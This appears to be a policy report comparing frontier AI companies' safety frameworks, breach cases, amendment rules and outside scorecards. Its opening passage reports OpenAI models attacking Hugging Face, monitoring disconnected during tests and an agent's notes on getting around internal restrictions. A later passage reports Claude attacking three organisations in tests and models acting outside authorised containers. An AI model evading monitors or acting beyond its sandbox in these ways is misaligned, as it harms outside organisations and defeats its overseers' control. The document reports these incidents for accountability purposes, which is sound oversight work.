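In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote that OpenAI identified its models as the source of the attack only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The letter also cited press reports of earlier warning signs, including monitoring systems that had been disconnected during tests and an agent's notes on how to get around OpenAI's internal restrictions.

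The 15 officials demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who reported problems, and stop this kind of test until it could show that it could run them safely. This is the most forceful official response to any of the six cases, but it imposed no penalty. The officials did not mention the Preparedness Framework. They relied on the danger to their residents and on possible violations of other laws, such as those on consumer protection and data privacy. California's attorney general, who can enforce SB 53, did not sign.

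### Who finds the breaches?

| Case | Who raised it | Status | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late tests (2024) | Anthropic | Admitted | Mostly the rules |
| Missing biology filters (2025–26) | Anthropic | Admitted, though not as a breach | The filters and an earlier risk rating |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | Outside readers | Unresolved | The rules, but not the disputed terms |
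| GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | The Midas Project | Disputed | Nothing known |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Journalists, campaigners and legislators | Disputed | Google published the missing card |
| OpenAI's possible Critical model (2026) | Outside experts | Unresolved | Training and monitoring |

Outsiders raised four of the six cases and the companies raised two, but six cases are too few to show how often companies break their rules or which company does so most. Anthropic's two admissions may reflect more candour rather than more mistakes, since a company that never publishes its own failures will look better in a count like this.

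Companies and outsiders also find different kinds of problems. Outsiders found missing documents, arguable definitions and apparent gaps between a framework and a system card, all of which they could check from published material. They could not see that a filter was off or that a test had finished late. However, neither of Anthropic's admissions involved a rule whose interpretation had major consequences for the company, such as one that would have delayed a major release. Companies may admit accidents more readily than overly generous readings of their own rules.

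According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests only after the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its own records. The table omits these attacks because nobody appears to have identified a rule in Anthropic's policy that they broke. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. The company also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of best practices.

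Representative Greg Casar was not satisfied with Anthropic's account of those attacks. In a letter of 2 September, his office complained that the company had not released the logs he had asked for or said how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container. That figure would help show whether the three attacks were rare, and outsiders cannot work it out from published documents.

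All four accusations from outsiders depend at least partly on the meaning of the company's own wording: "publicly deploy", "experimental", "in conjunction with" and "of all severity levels". Courts often resolve an ambiguity in a contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. AI companies could similarly follow the stricter reading of an unclear rule until they amend it. They would then have a reason to fix an ambiguity before a release if the stricter reading would burden them, and anyone could see from the amendment whether they had chosen the looser reading.

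## Which provisions are missing at xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon?

xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have made fewer definite promises than Anthropic, so outsiders have fewer grounds for accusing them of breaking their frameworks. None of the four promises an outside audit of its compliance or says that its board must approve amendments. Otherwise they differ widely. Meta names the posts in charge, Microsoft has the clearest channel for staff to raise concerns, Amazon does not appear to have revised its framework since February 2025, and xAI left several provisions out of its latest text.

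### xAI

xAI makes the Grok models. In a draft framework of 10 February 2025, xAI (2025) planned to release an updated version "within three months". The finished version, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, came more than three months after that deadline. The company released Grok 4 in the meantime.

The draft would not have applied to Grok 4 anyway, because it covered only models "not currently in development". In a disclosure attached to its next framework, xAI (2025) said Grok 4's training began in about September 2024. Only one model listed there, Grok 4.1, began training after the draft, and xAI released it after finishing the August version. The draft therefore probably never applied to any model when that model was released.

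xAI wrote that next framework to comply with California's SB 53 and dated it 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect. The company has since become part of SpaceX. In May 2026, Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, reported that SpaceX had disclosed a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok to investors. Former OpenAI staff and several nonprofits had already warned those investors about xAI's safety record. One of them, Page Hedley, called its practices the worst "nearly across the board" among frontier developers, according to WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI’s Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX’s IPO*.

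The latest framework took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) issued it in the name of xAI LLC and gave SpaceX's board and officers no part in it. Several of the December provisions are missing:

| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from staff | Anonymous reports of "nonadherence", with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation", as one way to discover incidents |
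| Checks on compliance | "Periodic audits" by the staff responsible for each risk | "Ongoing legal and compliance reviews" |
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | No number |
| Honesty under pressure | The model must be dishonest in fewer than half of test cases | No number |
| Outside review | xAI "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted information | No apparent promise |
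| Full risk assessment | No fixed schedule | At least once a year |

xAI's old limits were lenient, since a model could be dishonest in 49% of cases and still pass. Outsiders also could not run the biology test because it was internal. But the new text is vaguer. xAI promises to proceed only if a model's risks are "acceptable", and it refers to "risk tiers" that it has not published.

Some of the changes are improvements. The new promise covers development as well as release. xAI also now assesses the risk that people could use its models for large-scale manipulation. Lawyers and compliance staff may be better at checking adherence than the "risk owners" were, because the risk owners had to audit work they were responsible for.

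xAI still uses the term "risk owners" but does not name them or say how senior they are. It promises to review the framework "periodically", without saying who approves a change. It may reassess a model if the grounds for accepting its risks have materially changed, but it does not promise to explain a loosened safeguard to anyone.

It is unclear whether the June text replaces the December one everywhere. Their shared title suggests that it does, but the June text takes much of its new wording from the EU code, whose safety chapter xAI has signed, and no longer mentions California. If the December text still applies in California, so does its promise of anonymous reporting. If it doesn't, the changes look material, and SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification for material changes within 30 days. The June document neither lists its changes nor gives reasons for them, and xAI does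 not appear to have published either separately.

SB 53 also requires an anonymous reporting channel for staff who handle catastrophic risk, so xAI may well have one that its framework no longer describes. The public framework might be a summary of a longer version for the EU's AI Office, as OpenAI's is, although xAI does not present it that way.

### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the company's 2025 framework on 7 April 2026, is the only one of the four to create anything close to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Meta's Chief AI Officer "oversees" all testing and safeguards, and its Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for risk assessments and for updating the framework.

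The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, who presumably also leads the effort to build more capable models. This arrangement lacks the separation that the EU code encourages. Meta is also inconsistent about who approves a release. In one passage either officer can approve it, while in another the Chief AI Officer must. The Director does not clearly have a veto under either reading.

Meta had not finished its channel for reporting breaches when it published the framework. It wrote that it "is developing further protocols" that will let employees report anonymously, give them regular updates and protect them from retaliation. In the meantime, employees could use the company's general whistleblower and complaint policy. Meta does not appear to have announced that the protocols are ready, although its change log already lists them as additions.

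Under Meta's plan, all reports will ultimately go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director and an internal governance team, with no exception for a report about one of those two officers. This flaw would be easy to fix. SB 53 also requires companies to share reports with their officers and directors, but it makes such an exception.

Meta's amendment procedure is clearer than those of the other three. The company reviews the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or Meta's adherence to it. The EU code, which Meta refused to sign, has almost the same rule. The Director and the Chief AI Officer must confirm each update, and Meta promises to publish "a justification for the modification" in its change log.

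The log for the April rewrite describes the changes in useful detail but gives almost no reasons for them. It also omits version 1.1 of the old framework, which the document archive AGORA holds.

In that version, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". According to the log, Meta changed the measure for this threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the measure for the high threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

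This loosens Meta's rules less than it sounds. Meta must still stop developing a critical model until it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. In the summary table, however, Meta allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". That is vaguer than "moderate or lower", and someone at Meta who wanted to continue could cite it.

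Meta tightened other rules. A model now reaches the critical threshold if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas previously it had to "uniquely enable" one. The old framework covered only models more capable than the most advanced ones in existence, so it could have excluded a Meta model that lagged behind its competitors. The new one also covers models that are likely to be more dangerous than Meta's own earlier models, and any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "more rigorous", which is defensible overall but does not explain why Meta removed "Stop".

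For changes in practice, Meta promises to update a model's published safety report promptly if new circumstances materially alter its risk assessment. But it presumes that a model keeps its old risk rating after "non-material" modifications, even if these make the model better at something dangerous, and small upgrades could add up. Meta partly guards against this by measuring growth in computing power from the last version that had a published report, so the baseline does not move with every upgrade.

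The first known test of the framework was Muse Spark, which Meta released a day after the framework's date. Meta published a safety report and said it had evaluated the model extensively under the updated framework (Fortune, 2026). But Meta had spent the previous nine months rebuilding its AI systems, so it presumably did much of the work on the model under the old rules. Meta published the new rules and the model's safety report together, so outsiders had no chance to object to the rules before they applied to a release.

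Meta took part in METR's review of several companies' internal models, but its framework does not require it to do so again. Meta promises to involve external experts only "where appropriate". As it argues, outsiders can inspect models whose weights it publishes, but by then it is too late to withdraw them.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) has the same title as OpenAI's newer framework. It came a year after Microsoft's first version, and no later version appears to be public.

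Microsoft does not make any one person responsible for compliance. "Executive Officers" in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, decide whether to release a model. They must also check that staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before adoption, but Microsoft does not say who adopts them or whether this officer can block them.

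Microsoft relies on its general internal channels for reporting breaches and says that they cover the framework. It encourages all employees to report "concerns relating to this framework and its implementation", anonymously if they wish, and promises protection from retaliation. This covers more people than SB 53 requires, since engineers outside the risk teams can also report. Employees do not have to work out whether a missed test counts as misconduct before reporting it, although Microsoft does not say in the framework how it would investigate.

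Microsoft attached a change log with some reasons, but several entries are hard to interpret without the old text. In one, Microsoft writes that it adjusted how often it updates the framework "to align with regulatory obligations". In the first version, Microsoft (2025) promised to explicitly discuss possible improvements every six months, but it now promises to do so at least every twelve. Microsoft thus halved the frequency to match the legal minimum, since both SB 53 and the EU code require a yearly review.

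Because of the law, Microsoft must now publish all material revisions within 30 days. It used to publish updates when it adopted them, but only "where appropriate". Microsoft does not promise in the framework to justify its revisions, though its log suggests that it intends to.

Microsoft's change log omits at least one small deletion. The 2025 version of the framework gave automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as an example of a safeguard that Microsoft used when appropriate. The 2026 version leaves this example out, and the log lists only "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency". Microsoft may still monitor reasoning, and it never promised to do so for every model, but readers should not have to compare the two versions to find a change like this.

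Microsoft uses "qualified third parties" to test models or review its own tests, depending on the model's risk. Experts independent of the team building the model decide when to involve these third parties. This is sensible because developers in a hurry have a reason to decide that an outside test is unnecessary. For compliance, Microsoft relies on independent internal audit and board oversight, not an outside auditor.

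Microsoft also has a firmer rule on stopping than Meta's new wording. If it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it promises to pause both development and deployment until it can. It repeated this promise in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* answers to an international survey. No release appears to have publicly tested the rule.

### Amazon

Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025 and promised to "revisit this Framework at least annually" and update it as necessary. Amazon could have reviewed the text in early 2026 and decided to keep it, but no log or notice shows whether it did. The company also does not say who would have to approve a change or whether it would explain one.

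If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, Amazon's staff must send a report to the senior vice-president for the team that built the model, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. "Senior leadership" then reviews the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go decision". Including the security chief and a lawyer is useful because the senior vice-president has an interest in releasing the model. But Amazon does not say who makes the final decision or who is accountable for the framework as a whole.

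Amazon's framework has no channel for reporting breaches of the framework itself. It describes a security culture with slogans such as "when in doubt, escalate", and a process for responding to safety incidents such as jailbreaks, but neither includes a way for an employee to report that a team skipped a required evaluation. The company-wide programme for responsible AI is supposed to give all of Amazon "visibility" into adherence to the framework, so someone may be checking, but the framework does not explain how.

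Amazon hires specialised firms and academics to attack its models in tests, and it thanked METR for feedback on its safety framework. It said in its answers to the same survey, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, that it used independent outside expertise "where appropriate". Amazon does not promise an outside review of its risk assessments or its compliance.

Amazon has applied its framework to real models, including Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite, and published the evaluations. In July 2026 it began retiring most of its Nova models, including Premier, to concentrate on one new frontier model (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*).

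A harder test came on 1 December, when Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, a software engineering model whose weights anyone can download. On Amazon's unpublished test tasks, Ergo outperformed every other open-weights model the company tried, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

Amazon did not write the framework with such a release in mind. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon must apply security measures "designed to prevent unauthorized access to model weights", which it could hardly do while releasing the weights publicly. So to release Ergo within its own rules, Amazon would have to judge the model to be below all three of its thresholds, which cover weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It would also need to consider what people could do with the model after removing the safeguards, since Amazon cannot filter requests to copies running on other people's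 computers.

Amazon promises to publish information about its safety evaluations with each frontier launch. For Ergo, the important detail will be how Amazon tested modified copies of the model.

### The gaps side by side

In this table, "partial" means that the company has part of the provision or leaves its use to its own discretion.

| | xAI | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest framework found | June 2026 | April 2026 | February 2026 | February 2025 |
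| Named responsible officer | Partial: unnamed "risk owners" | Yes: "Chief AI Officer" and "Director of Alignment and Risk" | Partial: "Executive Officers" approve releases | Partial: "senior leadership" approves releases |
| Channel for reporting noncompliance | None found in the latest text | Partial: still "developing" it in April | Yes, through general channels: "concerns relating to this framework" | None found |
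| Amendment procedure | Partial: "review this Framework periodically" | Yes: two officers must confirm updates | Partial: one officer reviews updates | Partial: "revisit this Framework at least annually" |
| Duty to justify loosened safeguards | None found | Yes for the text: "a justification for the modification"; partial for practice | Partial: a log with some reasons, but no promise to give them | None found |
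| External review | None found | Partial: experts "where appropriate" | Partial: "qualified third parties" test models | Partial: "specialized firms and academics" test models |
| Reasons for past revisions | None found | Few | Some | No revision found |

"None found" applies only to the frameworks. A company may have the provision in a code of conduct, an internal policy or a document it sends to regulators.

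### Can ordinary compliance systems fill the gaps?

Large companies could reasonably explain some of these gaps by pointing to the ethics hotlines, internal auditors and board committees they already have. They may see little point in duplicating these for one policy. American law requires listed companies to let employees complain anonymously about accounting, and many use the same hotline for other kinds of misconduct.

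An established system has advantages. Its investigators have experience, staff may already know how to reach them, and internal auditors usually report to someone other than the managers they audit. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses of AI and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. A start-up with a well-written framework might not have the staff for that many reviews.

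The objection is that these systems mostly deal with violations of the law or of a code of conduct. Suppose an Amazon engineer tells a general ethics hotline that a team finished a safety test late. The investigator may not have heard of the safety framework, and may close the case after finding that nobody broke a law or stole anything. The engineer may also be unsure whether the company's promise of protection covers the report.

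SB 53 weakens this objection. A developer that violates the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53 breaks the law, so a hotline for illegal conduct should accept a report of the violation. But the investigator has to know this, and the missed test may be required only by a separate voluntary policy.

Microsoft solved most of the problem by adding a sentence saying that its existing reporting channels cover its framework. Amazon and xAI could do the same without hiring anyone, though they would also have to train their investigators to recognise a breach.

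Existing systems are a much poorer substitute for rules on amendments and loosened safeguards. An internal auditor normally checks whether staff followed the current policy, so if executives have weakened that policy, the auditor can still find perfect compliance. An audit committee might notice the change and object, but nothing in the four frameworks ensures that it sees amendments in advance. Companies need a specific rule for such changes, such as Meta's promise to publish a justification, and someone outside management to insist that they follow it.

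### Other developers

Most other developers publish less. Besides the seven companies compared here, METR's December 2025 list of developers with published frameworks had only Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA. Mistral and all Chinese developers were absent, although Mistral and China's Zhipu had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework. Mistral has also signed the EU code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that the public cannot read. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but also to xAI, which has published a framework, so publishing one does not guarantee a better grade.

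## How do outside scorecards rate these provisions?

The main outside scorecards rank Anthropic first, OpenAI a fairly close second and xAI well behind. They are less informative about the five provisions, because the two that give scores have no separate score for amendment procedures or for the duty to justify loosened safeguards, and they rely heavily on what companies have written about themselves.

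### Who compares the frameworks?

METR describes the frameworks without scoring them or ranking their amendment procedures. Its survey of common elements, last updated in December 2025, covers twelve developers. Two of the elements are relevant to drift: "Accountability", meaning internal and external oversight, and "Updating Policies Over Time". METR defines both as "intentions", so a company meets them by describing a plan. In *Published company policies*, its index of the documents, METR notes that listing a document does not mean endorsing it.

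The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades to nine companies, but not to Microsoft or Amazon. For the July edition, staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, mostly academics, then graded the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. The two areas most relevant here are "Safety Frameworks", which includes decision-making, audit and board oversight, and "Governance & Accountability", which covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.

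SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scores only the text of the frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve companies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for "may consider" than for "will", and published a quotation and a reason for each score. Papers from 2024 had proposed ways to grade frameworks, but according to Stelling and colleagues, two of them never applied their criteria.

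### How the companies rank

| Company | SaferAI: overall | SaferAI: governance | Safety Index: frameworks | Safety Index: governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | C | C- |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | Not graded | Not graded |
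| xAI | 16% | 16% | D | F |

The SaferAI percentages are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard. They also calculated that a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 75% on governance, while the median company scored 20%. This gap was the largest of the four areas they studied. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may mostly be a problem of adopting known practices, since banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades, whereas people may not yet know how to set a measurable limit on some AI risks.

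Some of the best governance provisions come from companies that do not build the most capable models. G42, an Emirati company, scored 38% on governance, more than OpenAI, partly because it promises a yearly external audit. This result calls for caution, partly because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which the researchers disclose. They also point out that a company further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to act on them.

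### Scores on the provisions themselves

SaferAI's study scores three of the five provisions, or close equivalents, separately. Its table also includes internal audit and board oversight, which could help with the other two.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
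| Culture of speaking up | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| External auditors | 75% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are from the study's appendix and differ from those in the main text in several places. For example, OpenAI's score for external auditors is 75% in the appendix and 50% in the text, so small differences between companies mean little.

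The provisions also count for very little in the overall ranking. Under the study's weights, the criteria on a risk officer and on speaking up each make up about 0.8% of a company's total score, and the one on external auditors makes up 2.5%. If Google DeepMind appointed someone like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and earned the same 75% on that criterion, its total would rise by about 0.6 of a percentage point. The individual criteria are therefore a better guide than the overall score to how well a company guards against drift.

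Several of the scores are out of date. Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, not the 2026 rewrite. Meta's zeros for a risk officer and for speaking up predate its April 2026 framework, which has provisions on both. xAI's 75% for speaking up was based on promises it dropped in June 2026. On the current frameworks, Meta would probably score higher than xAI for speaking up. SaferAI updated its online ranking in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the detailed scores above are from the earlier study.

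The Future of Life Institute's reviewers comment on some of these provisions, but the institute does not publish a grade for each one. The reviewers credited Anthropic for its responsible officer and its promise of outside compliance reviews. The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits. It found that companies with whistleblowing policies had made progress on reporting channels, but even the top-scoring companies scored at or near zero on some later stages, such as standards for investigations.

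### Why do the scorecards disagree?

**Unpublished policies.** SaferAI scored Google DeepMind 0% and xAI 75% for speaking up, yet the Future of Life Institute graded Google DeepMind C- and xAI F for governance and accountability. The institute's grade covers more than whistleblowing, but much of the difference probably comes from the evidence each rater used. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 0% because the company's framework has no reporting channel. Google DeepMind described its internal whistleblowing policy in the institute's survey, so the institute's reviewers could take it into account. xAI did not answer the survey this time.

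SaferAI's rule also excludes public policies outside the framework. OpenAI scored only 10% for speaking up because its framework does not promise protection from retaliation, even though the company has published a separate policy on raising concerns. SaferAI's reasonable defence is that a framework should contain a company's formal commitments and that large companies publish far more than small ones. But the score does not show whether OpenAI's staff can safely report a breach.

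SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but the watchdog AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that other scorecards count safety research and model cards, which favour Google DeepMind, while SaferAI's rewards explicit promises. Meta described in more detail how it would model threats and watch for new ones, while Google DeepMind used more phrases like "if deemed necessary".

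Companies now revise their safety frameworks so often that a yearly or half-yearly scorecard will usually be out of date for at least one company. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded xAI on its August 2025 framework, although xAI had issued a new one in December 2025. Their evidence sheet for OpenAI lists the Preparedness Framework but not the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published six days before the deadline for evidence.

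**Judgments about loosening.** One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", while Stelling and colleagues cited the same rewrite of Anthropic's framework as an example of a properly explained change. The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their promises to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

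Both views are defensible, because the reviewer judged what Anthropic gave up and the researchers judged whether it gave reasons. A scorecard meant to detect drift should rate the two separately. Otherwise a company could earn credit for explaining a bad change well, or lose credit for making a sensible one.

### Can a scorecard detect drift in the text?

SaferAI's method is better suited to rating these provisions than the Safety Index's, because SaferAI's criteria are fixed and anyone can check the reasons for a score. Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, which let the researchers compare versions.

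In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a number from its threshold for automated research. The old threshold applied to a model that could substantially accelerate progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, while the new version compared progress only with "historical rates". Google DeepMind also went from saying it would update its safety cases to saying it "may" do so. Between the February and August 2025 versions of its framework, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places.

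Stelling and colleagues lowered the companies' scores for these changes, but they list only which scores fell, not by how much. They also found no clear justification for the changes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had learned something or had just weakened a promise. Publishing the old and new scores side by side would give a rough measure of drift.

The Safety Index is harder to use this way. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions, but the institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and xAI stopped answering the survey. Worse practices at xAI may have contributed to the fall, but the ranking alone cannot show how much.

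### What if a company writes well and does little?

SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. Amazon got the highest score for securing its models, 74%, after describing its security in nearly three pages. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored zero. The scores would be the same if xAI's security were excellent and Amazon ignored half of what it had written, though Amazon may well have better security.

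Anthropic's 75% score for external auditors has the same weakness, because it rewards the promise of a yearly review rather than a published result. In its Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute similarly praised Anthropic's commitment to outside audits, but a reviewer in the risk assessment section found that the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". That criticism seems harsh, since METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments, although those reviews were not audits of compliance.

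That area comes closest to a rating of conduct, because reviewers graded the tests companies had actually run on their main models and not their promises to run them:

| Company | Framework | Risk assessment in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |

Google DeepMind is the only one of the five that did better in practice than on paper, which fits the view that SaferAI's method underrates it. But the differences are only one step on the grading scale, and different experts may have graded the two areas. The institute also cannot verify what companies report about their own tests, so it has to assume the reports are true.

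For whistleblowing, the reviewers also considered each company's record, and thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a critic, which a rating of the policy's text alone would miss.

The index grades companies on a common scale and does not check which of its own promises each company has kept, although the title of the winter edition's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), suggests a comparison of promises with conduct.

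Anyone checking whether a company followed its framework first has to establish which text was in force and which models it covered. As an example of a broken promise, Stelling and colleagues write that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. But the only framework xAI had published by then was the draft, which did not cover Grok 4.

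A scorecard could still list each company's specific promises and mark each as kept, missed or impossible to check. xAI would get a "missed" for publishing its final framework late, and Google DeepMind would probably get a "kept" for its yearly review. Amazon's yearly review and Anthropic's yearly outside audit would be marked impossible to check. A company that promised very little would have few misses, so readers would need this list alongside a rating of the framework's text.
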